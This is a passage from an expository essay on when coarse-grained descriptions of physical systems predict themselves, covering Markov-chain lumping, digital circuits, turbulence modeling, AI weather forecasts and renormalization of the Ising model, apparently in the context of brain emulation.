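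Another example is a random walk on a network of tightly connected modules with weak links between them. The walker's current module is closed. Rosas and colleagues assume that links inside modules are much stronger than links between them, which amounts to a gap in time scales, but their proof doesn't use this assumption. It relies instead on all links inside modules having the same strength, and all links between modules having the same strength. For the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, they show that the energy is closed if swapping any two of the atomic magnets leaves it unchanged. This result is more restricted than it looks, because the condition rules out ordinary magnets, where each atom interacts mainly with its neighbors.

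The example closest to a brain is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which every neuron is connected to every other. The standard rule sets the connections entirely from the patterns to be stored, so each neuron's input depends only on how closely the network's current activity resembles each pattern, and these resemblances predict their own future. Rosas and colleagues trained networks of 400 neurons on the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Summaries based on the symmetries predicted themselves 250 steps ahead much better than random summaries with the same number of values. However, random summaries are a weak baseline, and the closure depends on the rule that set the connections, so a network wired differently might have no level that predicts itself. Rosas and colleagues also concede that their method is hard to apply to data from large real systems.

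### Closed descriptions that miss the point

Some closed descriptions are worthless. A summary that assigns the number 1 to every state predicts itself perfectly. A component that is pure noise is also informationally closed, because no amount of detail would improve the forecast.

Rosas and colleagues give a less obvious case, a row of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbors contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The row forms intricate patterns, but whether the total number of ones is odd or even never changes. This summary is therefore closed and easy to predict, although it contains almost no information about the pattern.

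The diver's center of mass is also closed, but its motion doesn't determine how many somersaults the diver will complete. Predicting that requires the diver's posture, because tucking in speeds up the spin. Posture depends on muscles, and muscles depend on nerves. The center of mass is closed almost automatically, but adding the number of somersaults to the description makes it no longer closed.

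A useful description must therefore be closed and must also determine the observable. This suggests choosing the observable first, then looking for the coarsest closed description that includes it. For the chain with leaving probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, if the observable is whether the system is in A or B, the only such description is the full three-state chain. The purpose can also decide between several adequate descriptions. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies simplified virtual worlds for testing AI agents before deployment and finds that a world model can't be both as efficient and as interpretable as possible.

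### How errors build up

Few real systems will satisfy the conditions for closure exactly. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), which brings several theories of this kind into one framework, allows closure to be strict or approximate. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) gives a standard definition of approximate closure for Markov chains, under which a chain is ε-lumpable if the probabilities of moving to any given lump from two states in the same lump differ by at most ε.

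Suppose states 1 and 2 in the table led to state 3 with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.31, and a modeler used 0.30 for both. Each step then adds an error of at most 0.01 to the predicted probability of being in A. What happens to this error afterward depends on the dynamics. If each step multiplies the existing error by a factor r and adds at most δ, then after k steps

error ≤ δ(1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1))

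For r below 1, the error never exceeds δ/(1 − r). In the example, r is 0.3, so the error is at most about 0.014. For r = 1, the bound on the error grows in proportion to time, and for r above 1 it grows exponentially.

Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, prove that the error in a simplified chain's probabilities grows by at most a fixed amount per step, which corresponds to r = 1. This holds because a Markov chain never enlarges the difference between two sets of probabilities. In the example, a limit of this kind would reach 1 after a hundred steps and become uninformative, even though the true error stays tiny. The result is still reassuring for anyone who needs only the statistics, because errors in a chaotic system's probabilities grow no faster than linearly, even though its individual trajectories can have r above 1 and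 diverge exponentially.

A small ε does not guarantee accuracy for rare events. Suppose a system leaves one hidden state with probability 0.0001 per step and another with probability 0.0003, and it almost never moves between the two. A lumped model that uses 0.0002 is off by only 0.0001 per step. It predicts an average wait of 5,000 steps, but a system that starts in the first state waits 10,000 on average.

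### How digital circuits restore each bit

Engineers can design a system so that r is small. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* explains why they need to, using a circuit that represents a picture as a varying voltage, with 0 volts for black, 1 volt for white and values in between for grays. Each component copies or inverts the voltage with a slight error. Later components can't correct the error, because the slightly wrong voltage is also valid for a slightly different picture. The errors add up (r is about 1), so the picture gets blurrier with each component it passes through.

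A digital circuit, like the console's chips, uses only two values and holds outputs to stricter limits than inputs. In MIT OpenCourseWare's example of an inverter, which turns a zero into a one and vice versa, any input up to 1 volt counts as a zero and any input from 3 volts up counts as a one. An output zero must be at most 0.5 volts, and an output one must be at least 3.5 volts. If noise pushes a zero up to 0.9 volts, two inverters in a row bring it back to 0.5 volts or less. This removes the error before another arrives, so each gate in a chain of a million is as reliable as each gate in a chain of two.

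This requires components that amplify. As the input rises from 1 volt to 3, the output must change by at least 3 volts, so somewhere in that range a small change in input causes a larger change in output. Near the valid levels, the response is flatter and errors shrink. Because of the amplification, the design guarantees nothing between 1 and 3 volts, and the same circuit may read the same voltage sometimes as a zero and sometimes as a one. The bits then no longer determine what happens next, and a simulation would need the physics of the transistors. Digital closure therefore holds only while noise stays within the margins. It also covers only the bits, so a perfect simulation of them will run the program correctly but will not predict how hot the chip gets.

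## Turbulence: a system with no gap between its scales

Engineers can design closure into a circuit, but closure in a fluid depends on how the fluid moves. Hillerbrand's main example of a system whose scales do not separate is turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid. Like a laser, a turbulent flow has an enormous number of interacting parts and needs a steady supply of energy. But nobody has eliminated its fast variables as Haken did for the laser, because it contains swirls, or eddies, of every size, and they all affect one another.

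### The energy cascade

Wind blowing past a building sheds large eddies. These are unstable and break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, until the eddies are so small that viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, turns their motion into heat. In 1941 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov showed how to estimate the sizes and speeds in this energy cascade without solving the equations of motion.

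Suppose the largest eddies have size L and speed U. Their energy per kilogram is roughly U², and they lose much of it in the time L/U that they take to turn over once. They therefore pass on energy at a rate ε ≈ U³/L. In a steady flow, energy can't pile up along the way, so Kolmogorov assumed that the same ε passes through every smaller size. An eddy of size l and speed u then satisfies u³/l ≈ ε, which gives

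u ≈ (εl)^(1/3),  turnover time ≈ l/u ≈ l^(2/3)/ε^(1/3)

Halving the size of an eddy multiplies its turnover time by (1/2)^(2/3), or 0.63.

The cascade ends at the size η where viscosity removes energy as fast as it arrives. This happens when ul/ν is about 1, where ν is the viscosity (divided by the density). Putting in the formula for u gives η ≈ (ν³/ε)^(1/4), and since ε ≈ U³/L,

L/η ≈ (UL/ν)^(3/4) = Re^(3/4)

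where Re is the Reynolds number of the largest eddies. A simulation that resolves every eddy needs grid points about η apart in all three directions, so their number grows as Re^(9/4).

For example, eddies 10 meters across in a light breeze of 1.5 meters per second have a Reynolds number of 10⁶. The largest eddies are then about 32,000 times as wide as the smallest, which measure 0.3 millimeters. Simulating a cube of air 10 meters wide takes about 3 × 10¹³ grid points, and storing the velocity at every point takes about 760 terabytes. The largest eddies turn over in about 7 seconds and the smallest in 7 milliseconds.

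The largest and smallest eddies in the cascade are far apart in size, by about fifteen halvings, but eddies of every size in between are active. Wherever a modeler places the cut-off, the eddies just below it are nearly as large and as slow as those just above it. Even if the modeler could ignore all eddies between one size and half that size, the ratio S would be only 1.6, while Hillerbrand asks for about 10.

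There is a gap, however, between the smallest eddies and the molecular scale. Air molecules travel about 0.07 micrometers between collisions, thousands of times less than the width of the smallest eddy in the example. This gap is why the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, can describe air by its velocity and pressure without tracking molecules. The molecules appear in the equations only through averages such as viscosity.

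Kolmogorov's estimate of η is an average, because turbulence is more violent in some places than in others. The multifractal model allows for this by letting the speed of an eddy of size l vary as l^h, with an exponent h that differs from place to place. Gibbon and Vincenzi (2026), in *Is it true that no mathematical relation exists*, derive the ratio of the largest eddy size to the smallest from the Navier-Stokes equations as Re^(1/(1+h)). For h = 1/3 this is Kolmogorov's Re^(3/4). At Re = 10⁶, the ratio rises from 32,000 to 100,000 where h is 0.2, so a grid designed for the average would miss the finest motion in the most violent places.

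### The closure problem

For a fluid of constant density ρ, the Navier-Stokes equations state that

∂uᵢ/∂t + Σⱼ ∂(uᵢuⱼ)/∂xⱼ = −(1/ρ) ∂p/∂xᵢ + ν∇²uᵢ

where uᵢ is the velocity in direction i and p is the pressure. To leave out the small eddies, a modeler averages every term over a small region, written with angle brackets. Most terms keep their form, with ⟨uᵢ⟩ in place of uᵢ. The exception is the product, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. The averaged equation therefore has an extra term on the right, −Σⱼ ∂τᵢⱼ/∂xⱼ, where

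τᵢⱼ = ⟨uᵢuⱼ⟩ − ⟨uᵢ⟩⟨uⱼ⟩

This extra stress represents the momentum that the omitted eddies carry, and it cannot be calculated from the averages alone. Suppose the air in one half of a region moves at 5 meters per second and the air in the other half at 15. The average speed is 10 and the average of the squares is 125, so τ is 25. If all the air moved at 10, the average speed would be the same, but τ would be zero.

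A modeler can derive an equation for τ, but it contains averages of three velocities multiplied together. The equation for those averages contains products of four velocities, and the sequence never ends. This is the closure problem of fluid dynamics. It is a case of the general failure of closure, where two detailed states share a summary but have different futures. In the laser, the atoms settled so fast that the field determined their state. In turbulence, the largest omitted eddies change about as slowly as the smallest ones the model keeps, so they have no time to settle, and the equation for the kept eddies still contains memory and noise from the omitted ones.

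Engineers and forecasters make useful predictions of turbulent flows every day without simulating the smallest eddies. Yet in their 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that without scale separation, as in turbulence, predictions at the macroscopic scale "become impossible without simulating the entire microscale." If this were true, a brain without scale separation could not be emulated above the level of its molecules.

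### Large-eddy simulation

The meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky proposed the best-known method, large-eddy simulation, in 1963 to simulate the atmosphere. It computes the eddies larger than a chosen width Δ and approximates the effect of smaller ones with a formula. In the 10-meter cube, 10-centimeter cells reduce the number of grid points from 3 × 10¹³ to a million.

Smagorinsky treated the small eddies as extra friction. Molecules slow the faster of two neighboring fluid layers by carrying momentum between them, and small eddies do much the same on a larger scale. He represented this effect with an "eddy viscosity."

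νₜ = (CΔ)² q

where q measures how sharply the computed velocity changes from place to place (strictly, the magnitude of the strain rate) and C is a constant, often about 0.17. In the example, νₜ comes to some 200 times the viscosity of air.

The analogy with molecules is poor, since it borrows a formula from a case with a wide gap and applies it to one with none. It works as well as it does because the large eddies mainly need something to take away their energy at the right rate, and the model gets this rate right almost automatically. The eddy viscosity removes energy at a rate νₜq² = (CΔ)²q³. In a steady flow this must equal the rate ε at which the large eddies supply energy, so

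q = (ε/(CΔ)²)^(1/3)

If C is 20% too high, q settles at a value 11% lower, and the simulation still removes energy at the rate ε. The error mostly affects the smallest eddies that the model computes, making them too weak. This feedback keeps a crude formula from causing much error at large scales, but it doesn't provide a closure, because the true stress still depends on eddies that the model leaves out.

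The absence of a gap helps in one respect. Eddies just below the cut-off resemble those just above it, so a simulation can use the larger ones to estimate the smaller ones. The "dynamic" version of Smagorinsky's model, from 1991, applies a second, wider average to the computed flow, compares the stresses at the two widths and calculates C from the result as the simulation runs. Hillerbrand attributes the success of large-eddy simulation to local scale separation, meaning that the largest eddies are far larger than the ones in which viscosity acts. This difference in size matters because after many steps of the cascade the small eddies lose most traces of the shape of the building or wing that started it, so one formula can serve for many flows. But eddies of every size lie between those two extremes, and the cut-off falls in the middle of that continuous range.

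Large-eddy simulation works best away from walls, in flows such as wakes and jets, where it predicts average speeds, the strength of the large fluctuations and how quickly the flow mixes. It does worse where small eddies control the observable. Near a wall, an eddy can't be much larger than its distance from the surface, so the eddies a millimeter away are about a millimeter wide. These eddies carry momentum to the wall and so determine the drag, but a 10-centimeter grid can't resolve them. Smagorinsky's formula with a constant C also gives too much friction there. Engineers either use a very fine grid close to the wall or add a separate model for that layer. In a flame, fuel and oxygen finally mix at scales that the grid doesn't resolve, so the rate of burning needs another model.

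Smagorinsky's νₜ can never be negative, so it also cannot represent energy flowing from small eddies back to larger ones. Energy flows toward small eddies on average, but fully resolved simulations show that at a given place and moment it flows the other way almost half the time. The dynamic version does produce negative values, but these made early simulations unstable, so modelers averaged C over large areas or set its negative values to zero. The formula therefore gets the total energy transfer roughly right but is often wrong about the transfer at a given place and moment.

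### Recovering the small eddies from the large

If the large eddies determined the small ones, a model could in principle leave out the small ones. Lalescu, Meneveau and Eyink (2012), in *Synchronization of Chaos in Fully-Developed Turbulence*, tested whether they do in simulations. They computed a turbulent flow in full and recorded the motion of its larger eddies over time. Then they restarted the small eddies from a scrambled state and solved only the equations for the small eddies, with the recorded large ones as input. When the cut-off was fine enough, the small eddies converged to their original motion whatever state they started from, and the error shrank exponentially until it reached the computer's rounding error.

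This worked only for eddies smaller than about 20η. In 2005, Yoshida, Yamaguchi and Kaneda had found a similar threshold, about 16η by the same measure. *Temporally sparse data assimilation for the small-scale reconstruction of turbulence* (2022) reports that the small eddies still converge when the large-scale data arrive at intervals much longer than the simulation's time step, and that the size threshold stays the same.

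In the 10-meter cube, 20η is about 6 millimeters, so a record of all the eddies larger than that contains everything needed to work out the smaller ones. With a slightly finer record, at 4 millimeters, recovering them to within 0.1% takes about a third of a second. A turbulent flow therefore appears to have a level that is closed in Rosas and colleagues' sense, which counts the summary's past as part of the summary. It has this level without any gap between its scales. Sandberg and Bostrom's claim is wrong here even for exact trajectories, because the finest part of the microscale adds no information.

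The reduction is smaller than it sounds. A grid of 6 millimeters still has about four billion points, and because the threshold scales with η, that number grows with the Reynolds number as fast as the number of points in the full grid. Recovering the small eddies also requires solving their equations, so the experiment does not provide a model that needs less computation. The large eddies came from a complete simulation, and Lalescu and colleagues left open whether the method would work with large eddies from a coarser simulation, which would contain errors.

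Large-eddy simulations usually have a cut-off far above the threshold. With a cut-off of 10 centimeters, even a perfect record of the larger eddies would not determine the smaller ones. In *Dimensional dependence of synchronisation in turbulence*, Inubushi and Caulfield (2025) compare this to a game of telephone. Information about the large eddies passes down the cascade one size at a time, and instabilities amplify small errors at each step. The most unstable motions have sizes close to the threshold. If the record includes them, the errors are no longer amplified and the smaller eddies can be reconstructed.

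Inubushi and Caulfield also found that the threshold depends on the number of dimensions. They simulated a flow confined to a plane and stirred by a force whose pattern repeated four times across its width. Data at the scale of that pattern were enough to recover all the finer filaments within a short time, but slightly coarser data were not. They suggest that the threshold differs because large eddies in two dimensions influence much smaller ones directly instead of through a chain of intermediate sizes. They tested only one idealized flow, so the result may not hold for others, but it shows that two systems without a gap between their scales can differ greatly in how much detail a model must keep.

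### Lorenz's limit on prediction

A forecast of individual eddies has to start from imperfect data. In ordinary chaos, each thousandfold improvement in the precision of that data extends the forecast by the same amount of time. But in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that errors in some turbulent flows grow to full size within a finite time that no improvement in the data can extend.

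The argument follows from the turnover times. Suppose the data are perfect except for eddies below a certain size, about which they contain nothing. The errors spoil the forecast for eddies twice as large after roughly one turnover of those larger eddies, then for eddies twice as large again, until they reach the largest, whose turnover time is T. Since each halving of size shortens the turnover time by a factor of 0.63, errors that start arbitrarily small reach the top after

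T (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = T / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T

| Size at which errors start | Grid points needed to resolve larger eddies | Time until errors reach the largest eddies |
|---|---|---|
| L/2 | 8 | 1.0 T |
| L/8 | 512 | 2.0 T |
| L/64 | 260,000 | 2.5 T |
| L/1,024 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2.68 T |
| L/32,768 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 2.70 T |

The last step in the table requires more than 30,000 times as many measurements and extends the forecast by less than 1%. In the 10-meter cube, where T is about 7 seconds, the limit is 18 seconds.

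In a real fluid the cascade stops at η, and errors in the smallest eddies grow exponentially. Measuring those eddies more precisely would therefore still help, but they change so quickly that a thousandfold gain in precision would extend the forecast by less than a second. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) points out that nobody has proved the limit from the Navier-Stokes equations. It illustrates the limit with a weather model that forecasts storms seven days ahead. If the first halving of the model's grid spacing added 3.5 days and each further halving added half as much as the one before, even an infinitely fine grid would reach only 14 days.

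*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the main objection to Lorenz's model, that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for Kolmogorov's distribution of energy among eddy sizes, which belongs to three dimensions. The difference matters because the sum of the delays is finite only if small eddies turn over faster than large ones. In the two-dimensional cascade toward small scales, an eddy's speed is roughly proportional to its size, so all eddies turn over in about the same time. Each halving then adds the same delay, and the total has no limit. The atmosphere resembles the two-dimensional case at scales of thousands of kilometers and the three-dimensional case below a few hundred.

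Small eddies also may not limit forecasts in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensembles (sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states) for two winter storms. The initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths, which suggests that forecasts of such storms often fail because of errors in the large-scale flow. The familiar two-week limit came from Charney and colleagues rather than from Lorenz's argument. In 1966, they found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

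Once the errors have reached the largest eddies, a forecast can't give the position of any single eddy, but it can still predict the statistics. An engineer who wants the average drag on a car doesn't need to know when each eddy leaves the rear window, and two simulations can give the same average drag even if they differ on every eddy. Lorenz's argument therefore limits prediction of the exact trajectory, which would be impossible even with a simulation of the entire microscale if the starting data were slightly imperfect. Predicting the statistics often doesn't require simulating the microscale.

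Palmer also infers from this argument that no deterministic formula can represent the omitted eddies consistently, because the same large-scale state can lead to different outcomes. A random term can represent this uncertainty. The first weather model to include one did so in 1999, and most now do in some form. Palmer adds that many climate models still use deterministic formulas, which he thinks contributes to their long-term errors.

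### Weather models that learn the large scales

Most AI weather models go further than large-eddy simulation and contain no equations of motion. A neural network learns from about 40 years of reconstructed weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, and it makes longer forecasts by repeating the step. The data typically have a grid spacing of 25 to 100 kilometers. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models beat the best physics-based ones on common measures of accuracy up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

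Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models are so accurate because their data leave out small and fast processes. They ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which use time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasts were skillful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but for only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. Errors in the 1-hour version also grew at a rate closer to the rapid growth in a physics-based model. By their account, the coarse model learns how small processes affect large ones without inheriting the rapid growth of errors in the small ones.

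The Pangu-Weather comparison can't establish this alone, because a 1-hour model takes 24 times as many steps, and each step adds some error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues have better evidence from another of Lorenz's simplified models of the atmosphere, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the fast growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. Networks trained only on the slow variables mostly lacked the fast growth even at the finest time step, so the length of the step can't be the whole explanation. The fast variables these networks omit are separated from the slow ones by a moderate gap, being about ten times faster, yet they set the rate at which errors grow in both.

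The missing error growth produces strange results. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backward, which should be practically impossible, because friction destroys information about the past and reversing it makes small errors grow extremely fast. Their backward network still "predicted" the past skillfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward network. Palmer describes a related test by Selz and Craig, who reduced the initial errors in a forecast a thousandfold. The smaller errors grew very fast at first in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument implies, but not in Pangu-Weather.

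When errors in the starting state are as large as those in today's observations, an AI model's forecasts diverge at large scales much as a physics-based model's do. But using an AI model to estimate how much far better observations would improve forecasts would probably give too optimistic an answer. The observable in that case is the response to a change in the starting state, which the omitted scales affect even though they hardly affect an ordinary forecast.

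The same concern applies to the longest forecasts so far. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, until its forecast matched what had happened. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and some skill remained at 33 days. They present this as proof that such starting states exist, but leave open whether anyone could find them in advance, since the method requires knowing the outcome. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, so much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's faults. GraphCast's grid of about 100 kilometers also leaves out the scales at which errors grow fastest. The result shows that a coarse model can follow the real atmosphere for a month if it starts from the right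 state, but it is weak evidence that the atmosphere itself is predictable for that long.

Other researchers use neural networks only for the closure term and keep the equations for the large scales. *Sub-grid modelling for two-dimensional turbulence using neural networks* (2018) describes an early version that kept a coarse simulation stable beyond the period it was trained on. NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver for the large-scale flow with learned formulas for everything smaller than its grid spacing of about 150 kilometers. Chen and colleagues compared its ensemble version with three purely learned models and the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They analyzed 50 forecasts from each model, all starting on the same date in June 2021.

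In the large-scale atmosphere, rotation and layering make the flow nearly two-dimensional, and energy moves mostly from smaller scales to larger ones. NeuralGCM was the only AI model to reproduce this transfer. The purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but not the right transfer between scales. At wavelengths of around 400 kilometers, however, NeuralGCM had too little energy and its forecasts diverged too slowly. The comparison covers only one date, but it suggests that a model can emulate the statistics at each scale without correctly simulating the process that maintains them.

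### Morrison's argument

The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued in *Turbulence, emergence and multi-scale modelling* (2018) that the usual methods for connecting a system's scales are hard to apply to turbulence. She considers the main mark of emergent behavior to be universality, which means that systems with different parts behave identically at large scales. Turbulence involves many scales and shares some features of emergence, but in her view it does not fit the category neatly, and multi-scale modeling does not capture it. She warns against calling complex behavior emergent just because nobody understands it.

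Much of the evidence supports her. The best value of Smagorinsky's constant differs from one type of flow to another, and flow near walls needs separate treatment. The exponent h varies within a single flow, so even the small eddies are less uniform than Kolmogorov assumed. Smagorinsky borrowed his formula from molecular friction, and the weather networks learned theirs from data, so these successful models were not derived from the equations of fluid motion. Hillerbrand similarly complains that theories of turbulence remain largely unconnected to the Navier-Stokes equations.

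But a model can predict well without a derivation. Morrison's verdict still stands if capturing turbulence means calculating its large-scale behavior from the equations by a general method, as physicists can for the laser. Yet large-eddy simulation has for decades predicted that behavior while leaving out most of the eddies, within the limits of its formula, and weather models now do so more than a week ahead. Sandberg and Bostrom's claim requires this kind of prediction, because an emulator has to run correctly whether or not anyone can derive its rules from the level below. Without a gap between scales, modelers have to find those rules by experiment and check them again for each new kind of flow and each new observable.

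## Critical points and renormalization: when detail drops out without a gap

Liquid water and steam differ mainly in density, and the difference shrinks under pressure until it vanishes at 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. Near this critical point, drops of water and bubbles of steam mix at every size from the atomic to the visible, and those about a micrometer across scatter so much light that the fluid turns milky. A magnet has a critical point at the temperature where heat destroys its magnetization. There, patches of atoms with aligned magnetic moments also come in every size. *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (Wilson, 1982) puts critical points in the same class of problems as turbulence because fluctuations on all the intermediate scales matter in both.

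Yet critical points obey remarkably simple laws. Fisher (1998), in *Renormalization group theory*, gives critical temperatures that run from 5.20 kelvin for helium to 1,764 kelvin for mercury, so the atoms clearly matter. But just below the critical temperature T_c, every simple fluid follows the same rule:

density of liquid − density of vapor ∝ (T_c − T)^β,  with β ≈ 0.325

Going ten times closer to T_c roughly halves the difference in density in both helium and mercury. The magnetization of a magnet whose atomic moments can point only up or down also follows this rule, with the same β. β depends on almost none of the atomic detail, even though no gap between scales explains this.

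Physicists explain this with renormalization, which Wilson describes as a way to handle a problem with many length scales one scale at a time. They average over the smallest fluctuations, write down a model for what remains, and repeat the process on the new model. At each step they track which parameters grow and which shrink.

### Removing every second spin

The Ising model represents a magnet as a set of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Neighboring spins tend to agree. A number K measures how strong this tendency is compared with the disturbance from heat, so a hotter magnet has a smaller K. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to the product of e^(Kσσ′) over all neighboring pairs, where σ and σ′ are the two spins in a pair.

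MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group* carries out the procedure exactly for spins in a row. Take a spin s with neighbors σ₁ and σ₂. Adding up the probabilities for s = +1 and s = −1 gives

Σ e^(Ks(σ₁ + σ₂)) = 2 cosh 2K if σ₁ and σ₂ agree, and 2 if they differ

The middle spin is gone, but it leaves its neighbors cosh 2K times as likely to agree as to differ. A direct coupling K′ between them would have the same effect if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which is equivalent to

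tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Removing every second spin therefore leaves a chain of the same kind, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. If K starts at 1, repeating this step reduces it to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and then 0.01. In such a chain, tanh K is the correlation between neighbors (the probability that they agree minus the probability that they differ), and spins n places apart have a correlation of (tanh K)ⁿ. Neighbors in the new chain were two places apart in the old one, so the rule gives them a correlation of (tanh K)².

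The chain, then, looks hotter from farther away. Only K = 0 and infinite K, the rule's fixed points, stay the same. Every finite K shrinks toward zero, so the chain can't become a magnet at any temperature above absolute zero. But a chain with K = 10 looks well ordered until about the 28th step, when the remaining spins are some 270 million places apart.

The calculation gives the equilibrium statistics of the spins. It has no rule for which spin flips next, so it does not establish closure, which is about forecasts.

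### What goes wrong in two dimensions

On a square grid, the same step removes every second spin in a checkerboard pattern. Each removed spin has four neighbors, and summing over it gives 2 cosh[K(σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄)]. All four neighbors enter this expression in the same way, so spins that face each other diagonally across the gap now influence each other directly. There is also a term that involves all four at once. The University of Mississippi's *The 2-Dimensional Ising Model* (2014) works out the three couplings:

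K₁ = ¼ ln cosh 4K (neighbors on the new grid)

K₂ = ⅛ ln cosh 4K (diagonals)

K₃ = ⅛ ln cosh 4K − ½ ln cosh 2K (four spins at once)

At the critical point, where K is 0.441, the three couplings are 0.275, 0.137 and −0.036. The next step has to start from all three and produces more couplings. Lecture notes from LMU Munich show that if the model includes diagonal couplings, a single further step links spins at any distance. In two dimensions, exact elimination makes the model more complicated at each step, so physicists have to truncate the list of couplings.

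The simplest truncation drops K₃ and adds K₂ to K₁, which gives K′ = ⅜ ln cosh 4K. This rule has a fixed point at K = 0.507. Below it K shrinks toward zero, and above it K grows without limit, so the fixed point marks the boundary between an ordinary material and a magnet. The slope of the rule at the fixed point gives another exponent, ν, which describes how the correlation length (the distance over which spins tend to agree) grows near the critical temperature:

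correlation length ∝ |T − T_c|^(−ν),  where ν = ln b / ln(dK′/dK)

Here b is the factor by which the spacing between spins grows in one step, which is √2 for the checkerboard. The slope is 1.45, so ν is about 0.93. Lars Onsager's 1944 solution of the model gives exactly 1.

MIT's *The Niemeijer–van Leeuwen Cumulant Approximation* works through two other truncations. One replaces each triangle of three spins with a single spin that has the sign of the majority. The other moves the problematic couplings onto neighboring pairs so that the rule for the chain applies.

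| Truncation | Critical K | Exact value | ν (exact value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, square grid | 0.507 | 0.441 | 0.93 |
| Majority of three, triangular grid | 0.336 | 0.275 | 1.13 |
| Moved couplings, square grid | 0.305 | 0.441 | 1.34 |

Errors of this size are tolerable for a few lines of algebra, but the methods give no way to predict how large they will be. A refined version of the majority rule gets within about 5% of the exact ν, though the MIT notes call this agreement "probably accidental." The step itself occasionally fails. *Absence of renormalization group pathologies in some critical Dyson-Ising ferromagnets* (Kennedy, 2020) describes a chain with long-range couplings for which, at low temperatures, no set of couplings reproduces the statistics of the spins that remain after the step. It also proves that the first step works for a related family of models, including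 some at their critical points.

### Relevant and irrelevant parameters

A real magnet has many more parameters than K, such as couplings to distant atoms or the shape of the crystal. Near a fixed point, physicists can combine them into quantities u that each simply multiply by a constant at every step:

u′ = b^y u

*Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) classifies quantities by the sign of y. A quantity is relevant if y is positive, meaning its effect grows with scale, and irrelevant if y is negative, meaning its effect fades. If y is zero, the quantity is marginal, and determining its effect requires a closer calculation.

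For the three-dimensional Ising model, the distance from the critical temperature has a y of about 1.59, and an external magnetic field has a y of 2.48. All other quantities have a negative y, the least negative being about −0.86 by Fisher's figures. Each doubling of the scale triples the effect of the temperature difference, multiplies that of the field by 5.6, and cuts the leading irrelevant effect to 55%, so less than 0.3% of that effect remains after ten doublings. This is why large-scale behavior depends on so few parameters. Two materials that differ only in irrelevant quantities approach the same fixed point as the scale increases, so they have the same exponents.

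This sharing of exponents is called universality. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) suggests that "commonality" would be a better word, since there are many fixed points, each with its own group of systems. A system's group usually depends on the number of dimensions, on whether the spins are confined to a line, a plane or neither, and on how quickly the forces weaken with distance. In two dimensions, for instance, β is 1/8. Fisher reports that Kim and Chan confirmed this value in 1984 for a system that is not a magnet, a film of methane on graphite.

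Physicists now know some universal numbers very precisely. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, obtained ν = 0.62997097, with an uncertainty of 12 in the last two digits. They used only the conditions that a scale-invariant theory must satisfy to be consistent, without modeling atoms or spins. They say the result applies to the critical point of water and to magnets with a single axis. Reehorst (2026), in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, gives the first bounds of this kind to be proved as a mathematical theorem, but they only place ν between 0.565 and 0.690. The theorem covers a class of theories defined by a few assumptions. Reehorst notes that the belief that this class contains only one theory is unproven and rests on universality itself.

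Effects that renormalization classes as irrelevant fade only gradually as a system approaches its critical point, so measurements have to be made close to that point. By Fisher's figures, the leading correction to the power law with exponent β shrinks as the relative distance from the critical temperature T_c raised to the power 0.54. If the coefficient of the correction is about one, the correction is still about 8% when the temperature is 1% away from T_c, and 0.7% when it is 0.01% away.

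The second limit is that a weak effect may still be relevant. Suppose a magnetic field acts on each spin a million times more weakly than the spin's neighbors do. At the critical point, the field's effect grows 5.6 times with each doubling of the scale, so it rivals the coupling between blocks of spins after eight doublings, when a block is 256 atoms wide. Yet the field would be negligible by the ratio of forces that Hillerbrand applies to the Earth's orbit. Fisher gives the example of the magnetic forces between distant atoms in a ferromagnet. Theorists suspected that these weak forces mattered, while experiments seemed to show that they didn't. Renormalization showed that the forces are relevant and do change the exponents, but for iron and nickel by too little to detect easily.

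### Heavy particles and effective theories

Particle physicists use the same reasoning when they leave out particles too heavy to appear in an experiment. A model that does this is an effective field theory. Its standard example is the decay of the muon, an unstable relative of the electron, into an electron and two neutrinos. The decay involves a W boson, whose mass corresponds to an energy M of about 80 GeV (billion electron volts). The muon has only 0.106 GeV to offer, so the W boson never appears as a free particle. Its contribution to the process is

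g² / (M² − q²) = (g²/M²) (1 + q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ + …)

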